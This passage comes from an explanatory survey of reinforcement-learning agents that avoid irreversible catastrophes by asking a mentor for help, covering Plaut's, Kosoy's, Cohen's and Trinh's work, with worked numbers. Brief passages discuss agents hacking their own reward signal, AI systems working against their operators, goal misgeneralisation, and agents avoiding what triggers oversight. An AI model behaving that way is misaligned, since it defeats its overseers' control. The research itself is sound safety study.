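|p(x, m(x)) − p(x, m(y))| ≤ G × (distance between x and y).

If the agent is in state x and copies what the mentor would do in state y, the loss in safety is at most G times the distance between x and y. If G is 0.002 per metre and the states are half a metre apart, the loss is at most 0.1 percentage points.

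Whether this assumption holds depends on how the designer describes a state. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description based on size alone would violate the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know G or the description, but it must know how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about.

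An agent may be unable to avoid catastrophe even if the mentor's rule is easy to learn. Suppose the mentor swerves in one of 100,000 equal sections of a line and goes straight in all the others, and that doing anything else is fatal. The rule is simple, with a VC dimension of at most 2, but an agent with 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of finding the special section. If the agent encounters a million random states, about ten will fall in that section, so it has about a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that the problem is hopeless without local generalisation or something similar.

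### Asking only when a state is unfamiliar

An ordinary learner chooses the actions except in unfamiliar states, where the algorithm asks the mentor. This reverses the arrangement in OptPess-LP and DOPE, where the trusted policy runs first and the learner takes over only after meeting certain conditions. Plaut and colleagues call the learner the "default" algorithm.

One suitable learner takes a weighted vote among candidate rules. Suppose a car has three equally weighted rules for braking, each with a different threshold: an obstacle closer than 15, 25 or 35 metres. At 20 metres, two of the three rules call for braking, so the learner proposes braking with probability 67%. If the mentor says they would brake, the learner multiplies the weight of the 15-metre rule by about 0.37. At the next obstacle 20 metres away, it proposes braking with probability 84%.

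Before the car acts on a proposal, the agent searches its list of earlier unfamiliar states for the nearest one in which the mentor chose the same action. If that state is within a set distance ε, the car carries out the proposal. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor, does what they say, and adds the state and the answer to its list. If ε is 2 metres, for example, the car may brake 20 metres from an obstacle if the mentor once braked at 21 metres. But if the mentor has never kept going with an obstacle closer than 30 metres, the agent has to ask before it keeps going at a distance of 20 metres.

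The agent also asks for help at random, about k times in a run, even when the state is familiar. Without these checks, it could keep following a wrong rule in familiar states and never detect the mistake.

Unlike the switching rule in Recovery RL, this one needs no estimate of risk and no recorded violations. It also doesn't need a description of the catastrophe. The agent never observes the chances of catastrophe, so its actions can't depend on them, and the same guarantee therefore covers every kind of harm for which local generalisation holds.

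### From an ordinary learner to a safe one

The proof in the 2026 paper has three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions. Each turns a guarantee for an easier problem into a guarantee for a harder one, so a designer can replace the weighted vote with any other learner that has a suitable guarantee.

The first reduction deals with missing feedback. Suppose the mentor follows one of 32 known rules. A learner that chooses the answer given by most of the remaining rules makes at most five mistakes if it sees the mentor's answer after every step, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. An agent that checks at random on only k of the T steps may repeat a mistake many times before a check reveals it. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 5T/k, or about 160 with a million steps and 32,000 checks.

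This step assumes that the mentor's rule is among the candidates. Without that assumption, standard learners have regret of about √T, which is too large for the last reduction to work.

The second reduction adds the test for familiarity. If the agent acts on a mistaken proposal, the mentor must have chosen the same action in a state within distance ε, so the agent loses at most Gε in safety. Therefore

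total loss of safety ≤ G × ε × (expected number of mistakes).

For states on a line, the paper's settings for a million steps are 32,000 random checks and ε = 0.001. With G = 1 and 160 mistakes, an agent with a perfect mentor is guaranteed at least an 84% chance of survival. Lowering ε to about 0.00003 raises that guarantee to 99.5% but roughly doubles the number of requests, ignoring constants.

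Risk only accumulates during a run, but the total risk can approach zero as runs get longer because the designer chooses k and ε to suit the planned length. A longer run uses a smaller ε and more requests for help in total, although these requests make up a smaller share of the steps.

### From safety to reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still earn very little reward. The third reduction shows that the same algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Earlier regret guarantees of this kind, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, covered only finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where mistakes may be permanent.

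Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. A wrong first move in Heaven or Hell therefore counts as almost T lost points.

Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts. State-based regret is how much less the mentor would earn in the agent's states than in the mentor's own. Action-based regret is how much less the agent earns than the mentor would in the agent's states. For example, a mentor might earn 0.8 points per step on their usual delivery route, while the robot is in a quieter part of the building, where the mentor would earn 0.7 and the robot earns 0.65. The state-based regret is then 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 per step and the action-based regret is 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05, for a total of 0.15.

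Action-based regret is the easier part to limit because the agent's actions rarely differ from the mentor's, and each difference loses at most 1 point. In the example with 32 rules, this comes to about 160 points over a million steps.

State-based regret is harder to limit because one wrong turn can affect every later state. The proof relies on the safety guarantee holding for any kind of harm. Entering any group of states, such as the bottoms of all the lift shafts, can therefore be treated as the catastrophe. If the guarantee limits the total loss of safety to R, the agent's chance of being in that group at any step is at most R higher than the mentor's. Because this limit holds for every group of states at once, the agent's expected reward from its states is at most R lower than the mentor's per step, or TR lower over all T steps.

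In the example with ε = 0.001, R is 0.16 and the agent loses up to about 160,000 points of a possible million. With the smaller ε, it loses up to about 5,000 points. Local generalisation now has to hold for the probabilities of the next state, but rewards can change abruptly between similar states.

This result partly solves the problem of the cautious driver who takes over at 25 m/s and cannot stop in time. If that driver never exceeds 10 m/s, an agent with a small R will rarely be travelling at 25 m/s. But a small R also keeps the agent away from safe, more rewarding states that its mentor would not visit.

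### How the number of requests grows

If n numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of requests are at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

multiplied by factors that depend on the difficulty of the class and, for regret, on G. The exponent is below 1, so average regret and the share of steps with a request both approach zero. But it gets very close to 1 as n grows. The table leaves out all the other factors.

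| Numbers describing a state | Requests in a million steps | Run length at which requests fall to 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3%) | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 (10%) | 10^12 |
| 3 | 180,000 (18%) | 10^16 |
| 10 | 530,000 (53%) | 10^44 |
| 100 | 930,000 (93%) | 10^404 |

A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 10^8 steps in about four months and 10^12 steps in about 3,200 years. So even for two-dimensional states, the theorem does not guarantee that requests will become that rare within the robot's working lifetime.

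This is because the agent has to ask about states throughout the space before most new ones are familiar. Halving ε doubles the number of requests needed to cover a line, but multiplies the number needed to cover a ten-dimensional space by 2^10, or 1,024. A smaller ε therefore improves safety with relatively few extra requests only in low dimensions. Similarly, doubling the greatest distance between any two states in ten dimensions makes one term in the bound on requests 1,024 times as large.

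The 2025 paper had a weaker bound on requests, with an exponent of (4n+1)/(4n+2). For a million steps, that gives 100,000 requests in one dimension and 720,000 in ten. The newer exponent for regret is the same one Ortner and Ryabko obtained in 2012 for agents that can recover from every mistake. This suggests that learning is slow mostly because the state space is large, and that the main added requirement for safety is a mentor.

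### A bound with explicit constants

For one-dimensional states, Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm whose bounds have no hidden constants. It works for the braking rule even if an opponent chooses every distance, in which case a standard learner would never stop making mistakes.

The algorithm divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval it visits, and repeats that answer whenever a later state falls in the same interval. The repeated answer can be wrong only in an interval that contains the mentor's braking threshold. After a set number of steps in one interval, the algorithm splits it in half. The half that contains the earlier request keeps the mentor's answer, and the agent asks again only when a state falls in the other half. An opponent can keep choosing distances near the threshold, but the interval around it keeps shrinking, and so does the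 risk of each mistake.

If the line has length 1 and the designer divides it into g intervals, the agent asks for help at most 5g times. If the rule has one threshold, the agent's loss of safety is at most 4GT/g². The table shows the trade-off for a million steps with G = 1.

| Initial intervals | Most requests | Greatest loss of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 4 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 150,000 | 0.4 percentage points |
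| 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.04 percentage points |

Making ten times as many requests for help lowers the upper limit on added risk by a factor of 100. Nobody has settled whether a similar reduction is possible for every class with a finite VC dimension when an adversary chooses the states.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. One obstacle is that it needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building one is still an open problem. Even if a detector wrongly labels just one state in 10,000 as familiar, and each error carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the agent has only about a 37% chance of surviving a million steps.

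The agent must also observe everything relevant about its state. For example, a road with black ice may look the same on camera as a dry one, but the mentor's answer for the dry road may be dangerous on the icy one.

Computation is another obstacle. To handle an infinite class of rules, the weighted vote replaces it with a finite list that approximates every rule closely. For a class of VC dimension d and a run of T steps, the list may need up to (41T)^d rules. With a million steps, that is 41 million rules for d = 1 and about 1.7 × 10^15 for d = 2, and the agent updates all their weights after each random check. Researchers have found ways to avoid writing out such lists, but nobody has yet built them into this algorithm. The basic version also handles only two actions. With more than two, the agent runs one copy for each action, which multiplies the bounds by the number of actions.

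In the model, the mentor must follow one fixed rule from the known class and answer instantly. This excludes a human who becomes tired or changes their mind, and a driver who needs three seconds to take over.

Plaut and colleagues expect that data recorded before the run could greatly reduce the number of requests for help, since the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space. They would also like agents to learn from bad experiences that are not catastrophic, as a person does after food poisoning.

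### Learning without a mentor

Plaut and colleagues listed learning without a mentor as future work in their 2025 conference slides. Liaw and Plaut studied this problem because it may be impractical to have a human supervise every deployed system. Their agent can only abstain or commit to an existing policy. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

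Their algorithm never commits on inputs further than ln T (about 14 units for a million steps) from the most familiar one. It divides the region within that distance into small cells. In each cell, it commits until the results show that doing so is harmful, then abstains for the rest of the run. If reward changes by at most 1 point per unit of distance, a single trial loses no more than about 14 points, apart from random noise.

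An agent must be cautious from the first step. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always commits at the start can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. Their own algorithm has sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs, but its caution has two drawbacks. It gives up as much as 1 point on every input outside the trusted region, so if 2% of inputs fall there, it may lose up to 2% of the available reward. It also has to learn about each cell separately. For a million steps, there are about 2,800 cells in one dimension, 600,000 in two and 44 million in three, so in three dimensions there are far more cells than steps.

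Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing evidence between neighbouring cells and expanding the trusted region around cells that prove safe. They also acknowledge that their model does not include fully permanent errors. A robot at the bottom of a lift shaft can't recover, however long the run lasts. In their model, a loss of a million points ruins a run of a million steps, but an agent could make it up over a billion steps.

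## Can the agent become better than its default?

The agent that Plaut and colleagues propose learns to earn about as much as its mentor, so it will be mediocre if its mentor is. Some other methods are meant to let the agent do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor earns 0.5 points per step, the best policy that the agent can show to be safe earns 0.7, and the best policy overall earns 1. Over 10,000 steps, the agent would earn 5,000 points by matching the mentor, 7,000 by following the best policy it can show to be safe, and 10,000 by following the best policy overall.

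SOOPER approaches the best policy that stays within its safety budget. Delegative reinforcement learning, which Vanessa Kosoy developed from 2017 onwards, approaches the best policy overall, even in an environment with traps and no resets, but it requires a mentor who never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action.

### Delegation as an extra action

Kosoy's agent can either take an ordinary action or delegate. When it delegates, the advisor (Kosoy's word for the mentor) picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the agent had picked it. The agent sees both the advisor's action and the new state.

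The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis specifies how the environment responds to every action and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The number of states is finite, and the agent knows the reward in each. Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if, in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run and it takes a best action with probability greater than ε.

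The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and computes the best policy under it. Before each action, the agent delegates to the advisor if the advisor would never take that action under at least one remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it acts. After every step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes only actions that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates when there are none.

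As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor sometimes takes, and none of those leads into a trap. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take an action before taking it. If the advisor's behaviour on one floor of a building rules out every hypothesis in which the left-hand corridors are dangerous, the robot can go left on the other floors too. The rule is therefore looser than Cohen and colleagues describe in the paper with the destroyed-or-incapacitated theorem, where they say that Kosoy's agent repeats only what it has seen the advisor do in the same state.

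### An advisor who is right one time in twenty

Suppose a delivery robot returns to the same junction after each delivery. The usual route earns 0.5 points. There are also two side corridors, a shortcut that earns 1 point and one that ends in a lift shaft. The robot considers it equally likely that the shortcut is on the left or on the right. Under either hypothesis, the advisor takes the shortcut 5% of the time and the usual route 95% of the time.

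Whichever hypothesis the robot draws, it plans to enter a corridor that the advisor would never enter if the other hypothesis were true, so it delegates. It learns nothing when the advisor takes the usual route, because both hypotheses give that a probability of 95%. The first time the advisor enters a side corridor, the robot eliminates one hypothesis. This takes 1/0.05 = 20 delegations on average, with a 1% chance of taking more than 90. From then on, the robot takes the shortcut every time. Over 10,000 deliveries, the robot earns about 9,990 points, compared with about 5,250 for the advisor alone.

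The advantage is much larger when a task requires several good decisions in a row. Suppose the best route passes ten such junctions, and the usual turn at any of them leads harmlessly back to the start. An advisor who is right 5% of the time at each junction completes the route about once in 10 trillion attempts. The robot can learn one junction at a time, taking the turns it already knows and delegating at the next junction, so it needs about 200 delegations on average.

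Always delegating would not make the agent better than its default. Kosoy points out that in a bandit where every action is safe, even an advisor who chooses at random is sane, and an agent that always delegates to that advisor never improves.

### How large is the shortfall?

Let H be the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Kosoy proves that regret against the best possible policy is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). If the horizon is 100 million steps and we ignore all other factors, the agent loses a million points, or 1%, and delegates 100 times.

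The agent loses reward when it discards the true hypothesis, changes policy between intervals, follows a wrong hypothesis for a while, or delegates to an imperfect advisor. A lower η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis but makes it delegate more often. Longer intervals mean fewer changes of policy but more time on each wrong hypothesis. If η falls as 1/H^(1/4) and the intervals grow as H^(1/4), the losses from all four sources shrink at the same rate. Both settings depend on the horizon H, so the designer has to fix it in advance.

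The omitted factors are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.05 and recoverable mistakes that lose about 9 points each, the bound on the fraction of reward lost is 153/H^(1/4), times an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the bound is informative only for horizons above about 550 million steps, or nearly two years at ten decisions a second.

The bound also grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. If each of 100 cells in a grid may or may not contain a trap, there are 2^100 hypotheses, and N^(3/2) is about 10^45. Kosoy's 2019 theorem has no explicit term for the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues criticise the bound for growing linearly with it. Their better-founded objection is that the agent has to compute the probability of every hypothesis, which is impractical without strong assumptions, such as a short list of hypotheses.

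Even with a perfect advisor, the agent may enter a trap if it discards the true hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses, the chance of this is at most η(N − 1). For ten hypotheses and ε = 0.05, the table compares this chance with the expected number of delegations, using an explicit bound from Kosoy's proofs.

| Threshold η | Largest chance of discarding the truth | Bound on delegations |
|---|---|---|
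| 0.01 | 9% | 12,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 120,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09% | 1.2 million |

For a horizon of 100 million steps, the η that minimises regret is about 0.01. A 9% risk is far too high if the trap is a catastrophe, and cutting it tenfold allows for ten times as many delegations.

The theorem first appeared in a forum post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017). The post weakened the assumption behind *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the best action had to be the advisor's most likely choice. The earlier scheme had a regret bound of order H^(2/3), although its agent could not observe the rewards. At a horizon H of 100 million steps, the earlier bound is about 215,000 points, while the bound with the weaker advisor is a million, nearly five times as large.

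Michael Cohen objected in a comment that the result seemed to cover only ergodic environments, since one of the proofs discards all states that the agent cannot reach from the start. This appears to be a misreading, because ergodicity would also require that the agent can get back from the states it reaches. For example, if a robot can reach the bottom of a lift shaft from the depot, the shaft stays in the model even if the robot cannot get back out.

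### Advisors who can be corrupted or are already in danger

The 2017 post also covers corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the advisor are no longer reliable, for instance because someone has tampered with them. In each hypothesis, Kosoy replaces these states with a single inescapable state that gives no reward, so the agent avoids them as it would any trap. MIRI notes that the general protection from traps also covers harmful changes an agent might make to itself.

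This works only if the advisor never causes corruption and the agent can do nearly as well as possible without causing it either. Kosoy called the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", partly because it assumes the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe.

That assumption is especially strong when a disaster is already under way. Suppose a gas leak has a 0.1% chance of causing an explosion at each step until someone repairs it. Any delay loses long-term value, so a sane advisor has to take the fastest route to a repair, which leaves the agent little to improve. Kosoy's follow-up, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, therefore divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous and safe ones. The advisor has to be sane only in the safe states and may lose some long-term value in the dangerous ones.

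The regret bound then depends on how fast value is lost and how long the best policy needs to end the danger. If the best repair takes 20 steps, even a perfect agent has about a 2% chance of an explosion. An advisor who can't repair the leak will eventually face an explosion, and so will an agent that only matches that advisor.

### Mentee

Kosoy's agent needs a short list of hypotheses, whereas Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, considers every computable environment and has a correspondingly weaker guarantee on reward. Mentee starts with one probability distribution over environments and another over possible mentor policies. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, and it leaves exploration to the mentor.

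Mentee decides how often to defer to its mentor by estimating how much it would learn. For each number of steps m, it calculates how far it expects its beliefs to shift if the mentor acts for m steps, measured by the KL divergence between its later and current beliefs. It divides this by m, multiplies it by a constant and caps the result at 1. The probability of deferring is a weighted average of these results, with weight 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two, 1/12 for three and so on. Mentee also uses estimates from recent steps, which helps the mentor stay in control long enough to show a strategy that takes several steps. With the constant at 0.1, as in the paper's experiment, Mentee defers 20% of the time if it expects to learn 2 bits from each mentor step, and always defers if it expects to learn 10.

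Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero and that the value of Mentee's policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep learning a fixed amount from the mentor forever. Once it has almost nothing left to learn, it can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor acted. If the mentor's policy were still clearly better than its own, Mentee's predictions would show this and its behaviour would change.

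The same argument doesn't extend to the best possible policy. Mentee's beliefs become accurate about the results of its own policy and the mentor's, but they may stay wrong about anything else. If neither of them ever opens a certain door, Mentee may never learn what is behind it. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment would have to open the door eventually, and this kind of exploration is how such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an agent can have any guarantee stronger than matching a benchmark and still avoid being destroyed or incapacitated.

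The theorems also do not guarantee safety, because they measure value only from Mentee's current situation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

In practice, Mentee can earn more reward than its mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 75%. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor while deferring to it on 6.7% of steps. Mentee also earned more than three agents designed to become optimal in all computable environments, which explored until they fell into traps.

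Mentee did better than the mentor because the mentor walked randomly and soon left a dispenser, while Mentee could remember where the dispenser was and go back. However, the test was favourable to Mentee, because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and its actual policy was among those Mentee considered.

### Asking what would happen

The agent can also get help from predictions. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the agent specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a sequence of states and rewards that would follow if it used that policy. Someone has to supply the rollouts, perhaps with an accurate simulator. The agent can then learn that a corridor ends in a lift shaft without anyone entering it, and it can ask about routes that no mentor has tried.

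They prove that, in a large class of environments with irreversible actions, regret over T steps is of order √T and the rollouts take on the order of log T steps in total. If we ignore the other factors, a run of a million steps would have a regret of 1,000 points and about 14 steps of rollouts. A run a thousand times as long would need only about 21 steps of rollouts.

One omitted factor is γ*, which depends on the environment and roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case it makes both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to T. The agent might then lose a fixed share of all available reward and need help at a constant rate, which is no better than having no guarantee. The bound is therefore weakest when irreversible actions can do the most damage, which is when a designer most needs it.

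| Scheme | Eventual reward | What the environment must be like | What the helper must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor's | Similar states call for similar actions; there may be infinitely many | Follow a rule from a known class |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | At least the mentor's, from wherever the agent has ended up | Computable, and included in the prior | Follow a policy that the prior includes |
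| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Close to the best possible | Finitely many states, and a true model among N hypotheses | Avoid every trap, and take a best action with probability above ε in every state |
| Rollouts (Maillard and colleagues) | Close to the best possible, if γ* is favourable | Finitely many states | Show what a proposed policy would do |

### Improvements that nobody demonstrates

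Suppose the advisor at the junction never takes the shortcut, perhaps because they don't know about it. Both hypotheses now predict the usual route every time, so the robot can never learn which corridor has the lift shaft by watching the advisor. It earns 0.5 points per delivery forever, although 1 point is available. This is the same problem as in Heaven or Hell, where, as *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, no agent can guarantee the best result.

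The robot may even reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose there is only one side corridor, and the robot considers it equally likely to be a trap or a shortcut that the advisor would take 5% of the time. If the advisor ignores the corridor 100 times in a row, the probability that it is a shortcut falls to 0.6%, since 0.95^100 is 0.006. This reasoning is sound if the advisor knows the building, but otherwise the robot is treating the advisor's ignorance as evidence of a trap.

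The Golden Handcuffs agent also leaves unprecedented successes to its mentors, for a similar reason. Rollouts could answer the question, but only if whoever supplies them can already predict what is at the end of the corridor.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more modest goal for cases where the advisor is uncertain about the environment. The agent should do as well as possible given the advisor's beliefs. The post calls this "arguably the best we can expect". Pursuing this goal can raise reward but still allow a catastrophe. If the advisor is 90% sure that the left corridor is the shortcut, going left has an expected reward of 0.9 per delivery, compared with 0.5 for the usual route. An agent that maximises expected reward goes left and has a 10% chance of falling down the shaft.

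### Do traps deserve so much attention?

In an online discussion, one critic doubted that traps should be central to the theory. The critic thought a capable AI system was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about a system that causes one deliberately while working against its operators.

Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also come from some form of ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward signal does so deliberately, but without knowing that this would put it in a corrupt state. Similarly, one of the agent's hypotheses might predict everything correctly until a critical moment, then make false predictions that would lead the agent to do something irreversible. The true hypothesis would still rule out that action, so the agent would delegate. If the agent initially gave the false hypothesis a 50% probability, and that hypothesis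 predicted a 50% chance of the advisor taking the harmful action at each delegation, its probability would fall below 1% after seven delegations in which the advisor didn't take the action.

The critic answered that the hard part is having the right hypotheses. Kosoy thought that any system capable of such harm would need a rich set of hypotheses anyway, including models of people, so modelling the advisor would add little. The critic didn't expect real systems to have an explicit list of hypotheses. The 2017 post gives Kosoy's side limited mathematical support, since it proves that an agent can still learn from an infinite list but puts no limit on how long this takes.

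Kosoy also suggested a version for advisors with a small chance of entering a trap. The agent would have to stay within a limit like a quantilizer's, and would approach the best policy within that limit instead of the best policy overall. But if the advisor takes the correct turn at a junction 5% of the time, an agent that always takes it makes that turn 20 times as likely. Over ten such junctions, the agent makes the full sequence of correct turns 20^10, or about 10 trillion, times as likely. A limit loose enough to allow this would also let a one-in-a-billion trap become certain.

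The critic asked whether the scheme offers any safety beyond what a human could provide by reviewing every action. Kosoy said the current version is more or less a way to reduce the number of reviews. At the junction with the shortcut, it would need about 20 reviews instead of 10,000.

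## How do neural-network agents behave when they can fall back on a default?

Unlike Kosoy's agent, a neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses, so it has to recognise danger from patterns in its inputs. In experiments, neural-network agents usually do better with a default to fall back on, but they often ask for help too late. Asking at random can work as well as asking when unsure. Depending on the learning rule, an agent may ignore takeovers, come to rely on them, or avoid whatever triggers them.

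### Training a network to replace the supervisor

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) supervised agents that were learning three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, a person watched every frame and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. The researchers then trained a second network, the blocker, to copy the person's decisions, and the blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

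The supervisor didn't need to be good at the games, because the researchers chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | No catastrophes |
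| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

When the catastrophes were more complex, the blocker made them rarer but did not prevent them all.

This protection did not noticeably reduce the reward. The supervised agents learned faster and scored much higher than agents that were penalized for catastrophes but free to cause them, and the penalized agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes. The rate fell to 0.3 per 100 when the researchers switched off learning, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action.

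Neural-network agents can return to dangerous actions they had learned to avoid. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Once an agent avoids a danger, it stops seeing examples of it, forgets how bad it is, and tries it again. In Pong, the agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%, so the blocker has to stay in place even after the agent seems safe.

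The supervisor's time limits this approach. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

The blocker is harder to train when the agent is safer, because the agent attempts fewer catastrophes for it to learn from. In Pong, the blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, and the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per observation. When one observation in 166 was of an attempt, collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was of an attempt, so collecting them would take 110 days of continuous supervision, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year.

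### Asking for help in CoinRun

Saunders and colleagues suggested saving time by calling the supervisor only when the agent gets close to an unfamiliar situation. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall.

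This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. More varied training can prevent it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But designers can only add variations they have thought of.

Trinh and colleagues left the agent's training unchanged and gave the agent a mentor, a second network trained on the test levels. The mentor chose the agent's next action whenever the agent asked for help. In each of 1,000 test levels, the agent scored 10 points if it reached the coin and zero otherwise. Asking for help did not lower the score, but the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking.

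The researchers first tried five tests of the agent's confidence. A policy network gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For example, the agent might request help when its highest probability is unusually low or when the probabilities are unusually even. The researchers used the training levels to set each test's threshold, so a threshold that 20% of training steps would fail led to help requests on about 20% of test steps.

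All five tests improved the agent's results, even when it rarely asked for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became unsure only when the level failed to end as usual. Late help still had some value in CoinRun, presumably because the mentor could go back for the coin, but it would be useless to a robot that had already fallen down a lift shaft.

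They then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector trained to map familiar inputs close to a central point. It scores new inputs by their distance from that point. Deep SVDD did slightly better than the confidence tests when given the game's images, and clearly better when given the agent's internal features, the numbers the network computes from each image before choosing an action.

Asking at random worked about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the confidence tests. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent makes its mistake. If the agent spends ten steps near the coin and asks on 20% of steps, it has an 89% chance of getting help there at least once.

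Random asking would be a poor defence against a catastrophe that depends on one action, because an agent that asks on 20% of steps would face the decisive step without help 80% of the time. The success of random asking in CoinRun is therefore more useful as evidence that the other tests are weak than as a guide to preventing catastrophes.

### Why the agent did not notice the coin

To find out how much better a switching rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on the test levels to choose between the agent's action and the mentor's at each step. A real designer usually couldn't do this, because it requires the mentor's help in the situations the agent isn't prepared for. Both networks did far better than all the other methods, and better than the mentor alone.

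| What the switching network received | Requests when the coin was visible | Requests when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The game's images | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The network that received images asked for help when the coin appeared. The other network asked for help near ledges. This was a good strategy because many coins were on ledges, but it didn't depend on seeing the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. Running right had always earned the reward in training, so the agent didn't need to track the coin.

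This explains why the confidence tests failed. If an agent has learned to run right whatever the coin's position, it is just as confident when the coin is in the wrong place. A detector that uses the agent's features misses the change for the same reason. A detector that uses raw images can in principle notice the coin, but the coin takes up only a few pixels, and harmless changes in the background or the monsters affect many more. A measure of unfamiliarity is therefore useful only if it gives enough weight to the differences that matter. The theory of asking in unfamiliar states avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent already has a suitable measure of distance.

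### Does any test work everywhere?

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. They tested 23 methods and more than 2,600 switching policies. The expert was another program, and the agent also had to decide when to take back control from it.

This time, the agent lost points for every step the expert took. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, it averages 0.2 points per step. With a penalty of half that average, the agent loses 0.1 points per expert step, so an agent that hands over the whole task keeps 5 of the 10 points. If the penalty equals the average, it keeps none. Danesh and colleagues scored each method over a range of penalties because the value of an expert's time varies.

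The agent could not practise with the expert before the test, so the researchers used a rehearsal to choose its threshold for asking. A deliberately undertrained agent acted as the learner, and the fully trained agent acted as the expert. The researchers then used the rehearsal's best threshold in the real test. This worked well, because choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions gave little improvement in most environments.

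No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence tests did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, the reverse of the result in CoinRun. The difference may come from what changed between training and testing. A harder version of a familiar game can make an agent unsure which action to take, but moving the coin in CoinRun did not have this effect.

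| Signal for asking | CoinRun with the coin moved | The 19 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the action | Better than no help, worse than random asking | Significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 |
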